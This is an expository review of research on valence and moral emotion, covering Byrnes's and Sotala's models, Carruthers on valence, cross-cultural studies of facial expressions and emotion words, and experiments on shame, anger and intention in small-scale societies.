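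In later posts Byrnes tries to explain where the social drives come from. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a single circuit, still hypothetical, that makes people feel compassion for those they like and spite towards those they hate, and want to be liked themselves. In *Social drives 1* he divides its output into four kinds of reward, for sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval could keep people enforcing a norm once others did so, but could not get the practice started. Sympathy for victims might start it where the norm prevents harm, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes thought this was a good objection and suggested that such practices might first arise from non-social causes.

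Byrnes draws several conclusions about morality from his model. The first is that goodness and badness seem to be out in the world when they are not. If he likes the moon, the moon itself seems cool to him, because he cannot think of it without the positive valence. He suspects that this illusion makes philosophers more inclined to believe in moral facts. He admits that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it's false.

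Byrnes also doubts that moral reflection has a fixed endpoint. In mathematics, the axioms determine what can be proved, but a person who comes to like a certain way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, changes the rules for all her later thinking. Two people who began with the same drives could therefore end up with different moralities, or cycle through the same views without settling. Sotala similarly suggests that the order in which someone considers dilemmas could affect their conclusions, because when one side of a dilemma wins, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken.

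Even if reflection did lead to stable moral views, Byrnes doubts that everyone would reach the same ones. He accepts that almost all humans have the same kinds of drives but thinks their strengths vary a good deal, as in Tooby and Cosmides's example of a shorter fuse. These differences could change people's judgements in moral dilemmas, where compassion may conflict with the desire for revenge or approval. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he attributes sociopathy basically to weak rewards for approval and sympathy. He offers no measurements of how much the drives vary among other people, so his claim that reflection would lead ordinary people to importantly different moralities is a guess, as he says.

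### What could prove the models wrong

Some of this has support in the science of valence, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers reviews in *On Valence* (2023). When an outcome is better than expected, the brain sends an error signal and raises the value it attaches to outcomes of that kind, and it lowers the value when an outcome is worse than expected. Researchers also increasingly accept that people make intuitive choices by comparing the valence of the options. Sotala and Byrnes both go well beyond this evidence. The claims that felt affect stores the value function and that one signal determines whether each thought is kept or dropped are hypotheses.

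Sotala acknowledges that his model is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He says he would not have predicted from it that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements (accepting harm to one person to save more). If affect lies behind both the horror of killing and the wish to save lives, weakening it would not obviously favour saving lives. Sotala would have to specify which of the two depends more on affect before the model could predict this tendency.

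Byrnes has the opposite problem, because almost nothing a person does could contradict his account. He says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone goes to the dentist in dread, the idea of getting it over with must have been positive enough. As he acknowledges, a critic can still dispute whether the brain has a valence signal at all. The claim that it does is empirical, and neuroscientists could refute it by finding that several independent systems start actions and drop thoughts, with no common signal controlling them.

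There are signs of such systems. According to Carruthers, the appraisal behind an emotion directly triggers urges to act, separately from valence. The sight of a bear produces both an urge to run and a sense that the situation is bad, and the urge can arise without the bad feeling coming first. Unpleasant thoughts also don't always go away. People lie awake worrying, and they stare at road accidents. Byrnes says that anxious thoughts persist because of involuntary attention, a mechanism unrelated to valence. He may be right, but the more such mechanisms he adds, the less we can infer about valence from whether a thought persists.

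Addiction is a hard case for a different reason. Carruthers discusses it in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he set aside because it overlapped with earlier work by Richard Holton and Berridge. He describes addicts who make elaborate plans to get a drug that they neither expect to enjoy nor see any good in taking. He gives a milder example of his own, in which he plays one more game of solitaire even though he is bored with it and would be happy to go back to work. He concludes that people can acquire goals in two ways, one that depends on valence and one that bypasses it, so valence does not drive every choice. Byrnes would say that the craving *is* positive valence. Much of this disagreement is about the word "valence", by which Carruthers means something close to liking and Byrnes something closer to wanting. Addiction is a more serious problem for Sotala, because he locates value in liking.

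### Whether valence is a command or a perception of value

In *On Valence*, Carruthers mainly asks what a valence signal means. The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward argue that it is a command about the experience it belongs to: "more of this!" or "less of this!" Carruthers thinks it represents how good or bad something is for the organism's survival and reproduction. It represents this without concepts, much as people can see that one tree has more apples than another without counting them.

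Carruthers argues that if valence were a command, we would expect it near the brain regions that plan movement and keep track of goals, but valence signals mainly appear elsewhere. People would also look away from a gruesome accident, because the command would be to have less of the unpleasant experience. Instead they stare, which makes sense if the signal represents badness, because bad things are worth knowing about. He adds that if people based every decision on commands about their own experiences, they would always act to get experiences for themselves, even when they helped others.

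Byrnes's valence resembles a command about a thought. A positive value means "carry on with this" and a negative one means "try something else". The accident is therefore a problem for his model too, unless involuntary attention explains it. Carruthers also thinks that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so the two share a common scale but don't form a single dimension. This is compatible with Byrnes's model only if a later process combines them into one signal. Byrnes does accept that many systems contribute to the value before the brain settles on it.

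Byrnes and Carruthers also disagree about whether the badness we perceive in things is an illusion. When a hiker sees a bear and thinks "this is bad", Byrnes would say that the badness is in the hiker's brain. On Carruthers's view the hiker is representing something true, because the bear really is dangerous to him. This view would give little support to a believer in moral facts, however, since what is good for survival and reproduction may be morally terrible. For example, an ancestor who felt good about raiding a neighbouring camp could have been accurately representing the raid's adaptive value.

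Carruthers's account gives reasoning a role, because beliefs can change the valence of an experience. The same jump from an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the person trusts the parachute. News of the brother's crash could likewise make his absence seem less bad to his sister. Even if valence produced her moral judgement, her belief about the crash would have helped to produce that valence.

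### Guilt, anger and the limits of a single number

Guilt, anger and disgust can all be equally unpleasant, so a single number cannot distinguish them. In Byrnes's model, valence is only one of perhaps hundreds of quantities that the brain tracks, and a thought can bring up anger or sorrow along with its valence. Much of what matters for moral judgement therefore lies outside valence. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that guilt evolved to repair the damage when someone has given too little weight to the welfare of a person they value, and that shame evolved to limit the loss of standing when bad information about someone gets out. A man who has stolen money from a friend might find the thought of it equally bad whether he feels guilt or shame, but guilt would push him to pay the money back, while shame might push him to hide the theft.

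Valence alone also can't distinguish a broken promise from a cancelled train that seems equally bad. Sotala can explain the difference by appealing to appraisals, which he thinks sort events by their meaning, and Byrnes can appeal to the particular drives involved. In both accounts, the appraisal or drive explains why the judgement is moral, while the valence explains only how bad the event seems.

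Scientists also disagree about what counts as an emotion. In a dialogue in *Current Biology*, Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett describe emotions as "essentially contested concepts", with disputes even over which states to include. In Byrnes's model, even the idea of subtracting 3 from both sides of an equation has a valence, though few people would call that idea emotional. If every such evaluation counted as an emotion, sentimentalism would be true almost by definition. Price's calm perception that an act is wrong would count as an emotion if it made him less inclined to do the act. His debate with Hume is only worth having if emotion means something narrower, such as anger or guilt, or at least a feeling. If Byrnes's model is correct, moral reasoning depends on valence, but it remains open how much it depends on emotion in this narrower sense.

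Byrnes thinks English emotion words correspond only loosely to brain signals. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he distinguishes innate behaviours, which the hypothalamus and brainstem produce, from the emotion concepts that people form. On this view, people everywhere could share the innate behaviours but group their feelings differently when they talk about them. Studies of faces and vocabulary might therefore produce different estimates of how much of emotion is universal.

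## Faces and emotion words across cultures: how much of emotion is shared

Psychologists have tested whether people everywhere make the same faces and have words for the same emotions, as we might expect if they have the same emotional machinery. The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, shared valence, is that people everywhere experience some things as good and others as bad. The second, shared categories, is that they also divide emotions into the same kinds, such as anger, fear and disgust. The third, shared expressions, is that each kind has its own facial expression, which people everywhere make and recognise. Some leading researchers accept shared valence but doubt the other two.

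### Ekman and Friesen among the Fore

In the 1960s the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard each asked people in many countries to match emotion words to photographs of faces, and found high agreement. Ekman (1993) recalls that Silvan Tomkins had advised them both without telling either about the other. But their participants might all have learned what the expressions meant from the same films and magazines. To rule this out, Ekman and Wallace Friesen studied the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had little contact with literate cultures.

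*Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (Ekman and Friesen, 1971) describes a study in which 189 adults and 130 children heard short stories and picked the photograph of a face that fitted each one. The adults chose from three photographs and the children from two. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the stories. In the sadness story, the person's child has died. In the fear story, a man sits alone in his house without a knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave.

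The adults chose the predicted face 92% of the time for happiness, 84% for anger, 81% for disgust, 79% for sadness and 68% for surprise. Guessing would have given 33%. They chose the predicted face 80% of the time for fear, but this fell to 43% when one of the other photographs showed surprise. Ekman also ran the test in reverse, as the 2026 review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes. He asked people in New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised most of the emotions but had trouble telling fear from surprise.

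Results like these became the main evidence for basic emotion theory, which holds that humans have a small set of inborn emotions, each with its own facial signal. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The theory leaves room for culture. Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen (1969) wrote that cultures may differ in what sets off an emotion, in the rules for controlling its display and in what people do as a result. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, evolutionary psychologists welcomed the findings because the facial signals looked like the output of specialised evolved mechanisms. Such signals would fit well with Cosmides and Tooby's view of emotions as programs that coordinate other programs.

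The evidence from isolated peoples is famous, but until 2008 it came largely from three articles about four samples, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019). Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman, later published figures identical to some of their earlier ones but described a different method. He also wrote that when participants answered "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked them for an emotion term instead. Such answers might have shown that participants were not seeing emotions in the faces.

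### How a short list of answers raises agreement

Suppose a woman can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but cannot tell one unpleasant emotion from another. She hears a story about an angry man and has to pick the matching photograph from a scowl and a smile. She will choose the scowl every time, and the researcher will record that she recognised anger. If a third photograph shows a sad face, she can still rule out the smile, so she will be right half the time, rather than the third of the time expected from guessing. If she also notices that the scowling man looks worked up and the sad man does not, she will be right every time.

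Valence alone can't easily explain Ekman and Friesen's results, though. Happiness was the only clearly pleasant emotion among the six, so at least one of the two wrong photographs always showed a face that wasn't smiling. The Fore adults must usually have noticed something more than pleasantness, perhaps arousal (how worked up or calm a person is) or the particular emotion.

Asking people to choose from a short list of words causes further problems. People tend to avoid words they have already used, so some correct answers come from elimination. They can also learn the intended pairs during the experiment, and they can't give an answer that isn't on the list. When James Carroll and James Russell told people stories about someone who was determined or puzzled, people matched those states to the scowl that usually counts as anger.

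Barrett and colleagues report two sets of results that show how much the method matters. Elfenbein and Ambady pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people, nearly all of whom chose from a list. Srinivasan and Martinez let speakers of several languages use any word they liked. The table gives the percentage of predicted answers in each, next to the Fore results.

| Emotion | Fore adults, choosing among three photographs | Choosing from a list, faces from another culture | Free choice of words |
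|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92 | 88 | 49 |
| Anger | 84 | 65 | 40 |
| Sadness | 79 | 68 | 37 |
| Fear | 80 (43 against surprise) | 58 | 35 |
| Surprise | 68 | 69 | 32 |
| Disgust | 81 | 62 | 25 |

The figures drop in the last column partly because the task is harder. Someone who answered at random from the whole language would almost never say "fear", so 35% is far above chance, and these faces do carry information about emotion. But the high figures in the other columns measure how well people can choose between a few emotions, which is much easier than recognising an emotion with no hints.

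Studies of this kind also use posed, exaggerated faces, which people often don't make when they feel an emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that when actors posed for detailed scenarios, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable expressions. So a scowl is only one of the ways people express anger.

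People born blind offer a different test, because they cannot have copied facial expressions by sight. They move their faces in emotional situations much as sighted people do, which suggests that some of these movements need no visual learning. But they show the predicted expressions no more reliably than sighted people. They are also worse than sighted people at posing expressions when asked, so sighted people may partly be posing what they have seen.

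### Himba, Trobrianders and Hadza

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, dropped the stories and the word list. Their participants were Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northwestern Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant received 36 photographs of six African Americans posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted the photographs freely into piles, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The others first heard six words to guide them, in English or in the Himba dialect.

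In the free version, the Americans grouped the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces into separate piles but mixed sadness with disgust. The Himba grouped the smiling faces together, and largely the wide-eyed and neutral ones, but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When describing their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.5 words for specific emotions and the Himba 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

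When given the six words, the Americans sorted the faces into six fairly clean piles. The Himba still had clean piles only for smiling and wide-eyed faces. Gendron and colleagues suggest that even these piles may not reflect happiness and fear, since the smiling faces were the only pleasant ones and the wide-eyed faces showed the most arousal. They admit that they could not settle this with their photographs.

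The difference between the two groups is clear, but sorting is a demanding test. Without the words, even the Americans failed to separate sadness from disgust, though they can presumably tell the two apart. Some of the Himba may likewise have seen differences they did not use for sorting. Gendron and colleagues also emphasize the effect of emotion words, but the words raised the consistency of the piles only from 54% to 59%, an increase that was not quite statistically significant.

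Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, first tested 72 young people aged 9 to 15 in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea. Half looked at six faces and pointed to the person who felt a given emotion. All of these participants chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. For anger, only 6% chose the scowl, while 56% chose the wide-eyed gasping face that Westerners take for fear. The other half matched the faces to social motives, and 69% chose the gasping face for threat.

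Crivelli and colleagues then told another 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards a story and asked which of four people was about to attack. Of the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47%. The researchers connect the result with the wide-eyed stares that Maori performers use to frighten an audience in ceremonial dances.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gasping face means fear everywhere, because the Trobrianders consistently read something else in it, and agreed with each other more than the Spaniards did. Crivelli and colleagues mention that the participants were adolescents and that the faces were still photographs of a few white Westerners. In the first experiment 39% also matched the gasping face to fear, so for some of them it could mean either fear or threat. The Trobrianders and the Spaniards may well have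 agreed that the face was unpleasant and highly aroused, since frightened and threatening faces are both.

Crivelli (2017), in *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society*, showed 32 Trobrianders photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore and published as examples of basic emotions. According to Barrett and colleagues, the Trobrianders did not give the expected labels more often than chance, even for happiness.

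The Hadza of Tanzania are of particular interest because many still live by hunting and gathering, as our ancestors did when human emotions evolved. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. In one, 54 people heard a story and chose the face that fitted it, much as the Fore had done. They did better than chance only when the right and wrong faces differed in valence. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected face more consistently, so contact with other cultures may teach people some of what basic emotion theory treats as inborn.

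Gendron (2014) reports the same pattern for voices. Himba listeners matched emotional sounds above chance only when the wrong answer differed from the right one in valence. Disa Sauter's team had earlier studied British and Himba listeners and concluded that both groups recognise the same emotions in wordless sounds. The two teams disagree about whether the Himba hear a particular emotion or only whether the speaker is in a good or bad state, but on either account the Himba recognise valence in strangers' voices.

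### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion explains why valence should be easier to recognise across cultures than anger or fear. By valence she means a felt quality that ranges from pleasantness to distress. Every experience has some valence and some arousal, in infants as well as adults. On her theory, an experience becomes an emotion when the brain interprets it with a concept learned from language, culture and earlier experience. The woman in the hospital car park feels bad and worked up, and she is angry because she has learned a concept of anger that covers being let down by someone who gave his word. Someone who had learned different concepts might feel just as bad in her place but have an emotion that English has no word for.

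People interpret others' faces in the same way, according to the theory. *Context Reconsidered* includes a close-up of a woman who seems to be in agony or rage. She is the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister in the US Open, and once viewers know this, her face looks triumphant. If viewers need to know the situation to recognize the emotion, the emotion cannot simply be in the face.

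Russell called the view that people everywhere share some basic dimensions of feeling, and that cultures build the rest, "minimal universality". Gendron and colleagues consider this view consistent with their own theory. In their review of research on small-scale societies, Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can reliably infer one of these dimensions, valence, but not arousal, from an unfamiliar face.

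People might share an inborn mechanism for anger that produces a scowl, a shout or a cold smile, depending on which is most useful, so the evidence against fixed expressions does not establish that emotions themselves are constructed. Tooby and Cosmides's genetic argument for a shared design is consistent with this. The Himba and Trobriand experiments test what people see in faces. We would need other evidence to find out whether the Himba and Trobrianders have the same emotions as people in Boston or Madrid.

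### Expressions in millions of videos

Field studies in remote societies involve few people and a handful of photographs. By contrast, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyse facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). The software looked for 16 kinds of expression and recorded the contexts in which they appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions.

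Each kind of expression went with particular contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. Dacher Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that this supports Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal. Anwar's article describes the result as people sharing about 70% of their expressions, but Cowen and colleagues measured how similarly expressions and contexts go together across regions, not how many expressions cultures have in common.

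This method avoids the problem of forced choice, because nobody in the videos was taking a test. But ZME Science reports that the team trained its software on labels from English speakers in India, so it found expressions that fit English emotion categories and might have missed others. An expression at a wedding also doesn't show what the person felt, since people everywhere may smile at weddings to be polite. And almost everyone who appears in online videos belongs to the connected modern world, whose influence Ekman had gone to New Guinea to avoid.

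*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analyses 45,231 facial reactions to emotional videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. People's reports of their feelings varied along 21 dimensions, and their expressions predicted at least 12 of these. In Japan, the same feelings often went with stronger or weaker facial movements than elsewhere, and individuals within each culture differed greatly. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), people in six countries, including Ethiopia, gave matching labels to expressions of 12 emotions or states, among them anger, disgust, fear and sadness.

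These results are hard to explain if only valence is shared. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness are all unpleasant, so people who recognised only valence could not have told them apart. A defender of constructed emotion can answer that the six countries have schools, television and the internet, and that people may have learned the categories from each other. If so, shared learning must be powerful enough to produce much the same categories in very different languages.

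Recent reviews have moved away from the six basic expressions but still describe some structure that cultures share. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review on making artificial characters more culturally realistic, reports that people in East Asia often do worse than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. It also reports that a broad smile can make someone seem competent in the West but naive or incompetent in the East. The review describes work by Rachael Jack and colleagues in which British and Chinese participants judged thousands of random facial movements on a computer-generated head. Barrett and colleagues write that this produced 62 distinct expressions, which Jack's team could summarise as four broad patterns that differed in valence, arousal and dominance.

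### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Vocabulary offers evidence that does not depend on faces. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019) studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They looked for colexification, where one word covers two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that can mean grief or regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that can mean grief or anxiety. If many languages use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably think of those emotions as similar. Jackson's team used these overlaps to draw a network of emotion concepts for each language family, then compared the networks.

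The networks differed a great deal between language families. Anger was close to envy in the languages of the north-eastern Caucasus, but in Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian, it was closer to hate, badness and pride. Language families spoken near each other had more similar networks, as expected if people pick up ways of thinking about emotion from their neighbours. An English speaker who translates a word as "anger" may therefore miss part of what it means.

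But in all the language families, the best predictors of which emotions were grouped together were valence (pleasantness) and arousal. People across the world were much more likely to use one word for two unpleasant emotions than for a pleasant and an unpleasant one. This is strong evidence for shared valence because it comes from many languages and no experimenter supplied a list of answers. It is weaker evidence about the emotions themselves, since two feelings can share a word because one often leads to the other, and people can feel differences that their language doesn't mark.

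### What the tagging view needs

The view that emotions tag thoughts as good or bad requires people everywhere to have some mechanism for making the tags. Of the three claims these studies test, the view depends only on shared valence, which has the best support, both from Hadza and Himba participants and from the vocabularies of thousands of languages. Shared emotion categories have moderate support in connected societies and much less in isolated ones. The evidence on expressions supports a shared tendency, such as smiling when happy, but counts against a fixed code linking expressions to emotions.

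However, the studies measure valence as a feeling. Byrnes's signal that keeps or discards a thought could be universal even if people described their feelings differently, and nobody can read that signal from a face or a dictionary. People who share valence can also attach it to different things. For example, two people can both find some things bad but disagree about whether eating pork is one of them.

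Whether cultures share emotion categories matters for moral judgement, because valence alone cannot distinguish a broken promise from a cancelled train. If valence were the only part of emotion that all humans share, each culture would have to build its own emotions for condemning people. Faces and words are indirect evidence of whether a particular emotion has the same design everywhere. Researchers have tested this more directly for shame by asking what sets it off and how strongly.

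## Shame in fifteen small-scale societies: an emotion that tracks what others condemn

The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues, including Tooby and Cosmides, think shame evolved because our ancestors could not survive without other people's help. A man who was ill or had caught nothing for a week needed his neighbours to feed him, and they would be less willing if they knew he was a thief. Sznycer calls this change devaluation. The neighbours give less weight to the man's welfare, so they help him less and harm him more readily. On this hypothesis, shame serves both to prevent devaluation and, once discreditable facts are out, to limit it by making people withdraw or appease others.

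Shame also has to work in advance, since someone tempted to steal can't wait to see how the neighbours react. According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, anticipated shame carries an estimate of how much others would devalue the person, weighted by the odds of discovery. Suppose a stolen goat is worth 5 to a man, being devalued would lose him 20, and he has a 50% chance of being found out. His expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the theft would leave him worse off by 5, and the thought of it should feel shameful enough to stop him. If his shame is too weak, he takes the goat and loses more than he gains. If it is too strong, he gives up things that would have been worth the disapproval. Anticipated shame therefore has valence both as an unpleasant feeling and as a signal of how much he stands to lose.

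### What people are ashamed of and what others hold against them

If the hypothesis is right, people should feel most ashamed of whatever their community views most negatively. Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues tested this in the United States, India and Israel (*Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, 2016). Some participants rated how negatively they would view a person who, for example, took poor care of his children or had bad table manners. Others rated how much shame they would feel in that person's place. The correlation between the average ratings was 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel.

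A second study added sadness and anxiety. Among Americans, the correlation with devaluation was 0.79 for shame, 0.37 for anxiety and 0.23 for sadness. All three emotions are unpleasant, so the correlations would have been similar if participants had simply been reporting how bad they would feel.

These three countries are in close contact through trade and the media, which might explain why they agree. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 899 people in 15 small-scale communities (*Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, 2018). The communities included Shuar foragers and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon, herders in Tuva and Mongolia, Amazigh farmers in Morocco, the Ik of Uganda and fishing communities in Japan. The 12 scenarios covered theft, broken promises, stinginess and laziness, but also being ugly, sickly or a bad storyteller. The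 researchers randomly assigned people to rate either shame or devaluation, using a scale from 1 to 4 in nearly every community. The shame questions used the local word for shame and did not mention anyone else's opinion.

The table gives average ratings from three of the communities. The first number in each pair is how negatively people would view someone else, and the second is how much shame they would feel themselves.

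| Scenario | Enugu, Nigeria | Coquimbo, Chile | Ik, Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals from the community | 3.90 / 3.85 | 3.77 / 3.81 | 3.38 / 3.15 |
| Breaks promises | 3.65 / 3.78 | 3.27 / 3.23 | 2.00 / 2.43 |
| Is stingy | 3.68 / 3.75 | 2.68 / 2.50 | 1.93 / 2.48 |
| Is not intelligent | 2.50 / 3.25 | 1.50 / 2.77 | 2.41 / 2.33 |
| Is ugly | 1.95 / 1.98 | 1.32 / 1.57 | 1.93 / 2.15 |

Across the 12 scenarios, the correlation between shame and local devaluation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody could have produced this correlation by matching one answer to another. Shame in each community also correlated with devaluation in the other 14, at 0.69 on average, though the correlation for one pair was only 0.21. Similarity in location, language or religion did not explain how closely communities agreed, so they probably did not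 pick up these attitudes from each other.

The match was closer in some societies than in others. In Enugu, people viewed stinginess more negatively than anything except theft. The Ik viewed it about as mildly as ugliness, yet the Ik who rated shame ranked stinginess third of the 12.

Some of the agreement between communities also comes from the wording. The researchers deliberately wrote "He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week". Calling a man lazy already criticises him, so two communities can agree that laziness is bad but disagree about who is lazy. Sznycer and colleagues accept that scenarios specific to one culture would produce less agreement. In a follow-up to the 2016 study, they used situations that Indians and Americans judge differently, and shame no longer matched the foreign ratings. This fits the hypothesis, since a person depends on the goodwill of neighbours rather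 than of strangers abroad.

Devaluation is also broader than moral condemnation. Few people think the ugly or the sickly deserve punishment, so viewing them negatively is not a moral judgement by Avramova and Inbar's test. Shame seems to respond to anything that lowers a person's standing, including wrongdoing. In most of the communities, theft lowered standing more than anything else on the list.

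### Whether the ratings measure an emotion

A woman who reads "You steal from members of your community" may feel nothing but still mark 4 for shame, because she knows that people in her community despise thieves. Her neighbour, asked to rate a thief, also marks 4. If most participants answered like this, the correlations show only that people in a village agree about what is bad.

Sznycer has raised this problem himself, in two papers with other colleagues. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the American study with 81 students in Hawaii and found a correlation of 0.73. They warn that people who have never been in a situation may rate their shame by imagining how they would view someone else in it, which is what the other group was asked to do. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High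 Precision*, used 75 everyday acts, such as yelling at a rock concert, on the metro or in a library. They found correlations of 0.95 in the United States and 0.80 in India, but concede that both groups may just have been rating how wrong each act was.

They reply with other kinds of evidence. Victims of rape and torture often feel shame although they have done nothing wrong. In experiments, people whom others devalue report more shame even if they know they behaved well, and the same act causes more shame in public than in private. *Cross-cultural evidence that shame is a defense against reputational damage* (Argaman, Sznycer and colleagues, 2026) reported that people in six countries, including Japan, China and Spain, felt more shame about public failures than private ones, and more about failing at abilities that others value highly. A list of wrong acts would not predict either result,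 since an act is no more wrong when somebody is watching.

On a seven-point scale, the Hawaiian students expected more shame if an accident disfigured their face (5.1) than if they had poor table manners (4.7). Yet they viewed other people much more negatively for bad manners (4.3) than for disfigurement (1.6). They would not have answered this way if they were only reporting what people disapprove of, so their shame ratings probably reflect shame at least in part. But the answers also count against a precise match between shame and others' disapproval, because they suggest that people feel ashamed of misfortunes that others hardly hold against them.

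Sznycer and colleagues also argue that imagined shame is the right thing to measure, because people have to decide what to do before they see anyone's reaction. This is reasonable if imagining an act produces the same signal as seriously considering it, but the ratings cannot show whether it does. Leroux and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the match holds for real events and for measures other than self-report. A supporter of constructed emotion could add that the local words for shame may not all name the same emotion.

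*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports an experiment that did induce the emotions, using a task that varied how much harm participants caused and how responsible they were for it. The amount of harm had more effect on guilt, and responsibility had more effect on shame. Guilt also motivated compensation more strongly than shame did. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) similarly reports that people were more generous when they knew how their choices would affect others, and that guilt seemed to explain this better than fear of being judged. So even if Sznycer is right about shame, much decent behaviour may not depend on it.

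### Anger at being given too little weight

Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides have a parallel theory of anger, which starts from the weight that one person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form of cyberaggression* states the rule. A person will do something that benefits them by b and costs you c when

b > w × c

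where w is the weight they give your welfare. If w is 1, they care about you as much as about themselves.

Suppose the brother who never turned up to drive his mother to hospital had decided to stay in bed. Staying in bed was worth 2 to him, and his sister lost 10 because he was absent. If he gave her welfare a weight of 0.2, he would have counted her loss as 0.2 × 10 = 2, equal to his gain, so his choice implies a weight below 0.2. She is angry because she expected a weight of 0.5, at which he would have counted her loss as 5 and got up. If he had missed the appointment for a job interview worth 6 to him, she could infer only that his weight was below 0.6, which is compatible with what she expected.

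On this theory, anger is a way of bargaining. The angry person threatens to withdraw help or do harm until the other person gives more weight to the angry person's welfare. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* lists three predictions: anger should increase with the harm to the victim, decrease with the benefit to the offender, and be stronger when the offender caused the harm deliberately. The last follows because an accident is weak evidence of how much the offender cares. If a lorry hit the brother's car, he made no choice that would show his sister how much weight he gives her welfare.

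People with more bargaining power should also expect others to give their interests more weight, and should get angry more easily. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* describes findings by Sell and colleagues that physically stronger male students in the United States were more prone to anger and felt more entitled. Among Aka hunter-gatherers, stronger people had a reputation for anger. These are correlations, and strong people may have learned that anger works for them.

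The link with strength also shows that this anger is far from a moral verdict. A strong man may resent treatment that a weaker man would put up with, but that does not make the treatment more wrong. Hume would not have called such anger moral, because it depends on the man's own interests. To get from anger to moral judgement, people must be able to make the same calculation on behalf of someone else, using the weight they think anyone is owed. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* does list the theory among proposed explanations of moral judgement, alongside theories in which people judge an act by what the parties could have agreed to.

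### Intention in ten societies

If a universal anger mechanism of this kind produces moral verdicts, people everywhere should judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. To test this, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett (not the Barrett of constructed emotion), Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight of the societies were small-scale, made up of foragers, herders or gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community the researchers class as Western.

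Each participant heard four stories, about someone hitting another person, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag or breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose and in others by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. Other versions did not state his intention but gave him a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what others would think of him.

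Overall, acting on purpose or with a motive raised by a factor of five the odds of a verdict one step more severe. If an accident had a 20% chance of such a verdict (odds of 1 to 4), the same act done on purpose would have a 56% chance (odds of 5 to 4). The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some societies it made little or no difference even for poisoning a well, which participants thought did the most harm.

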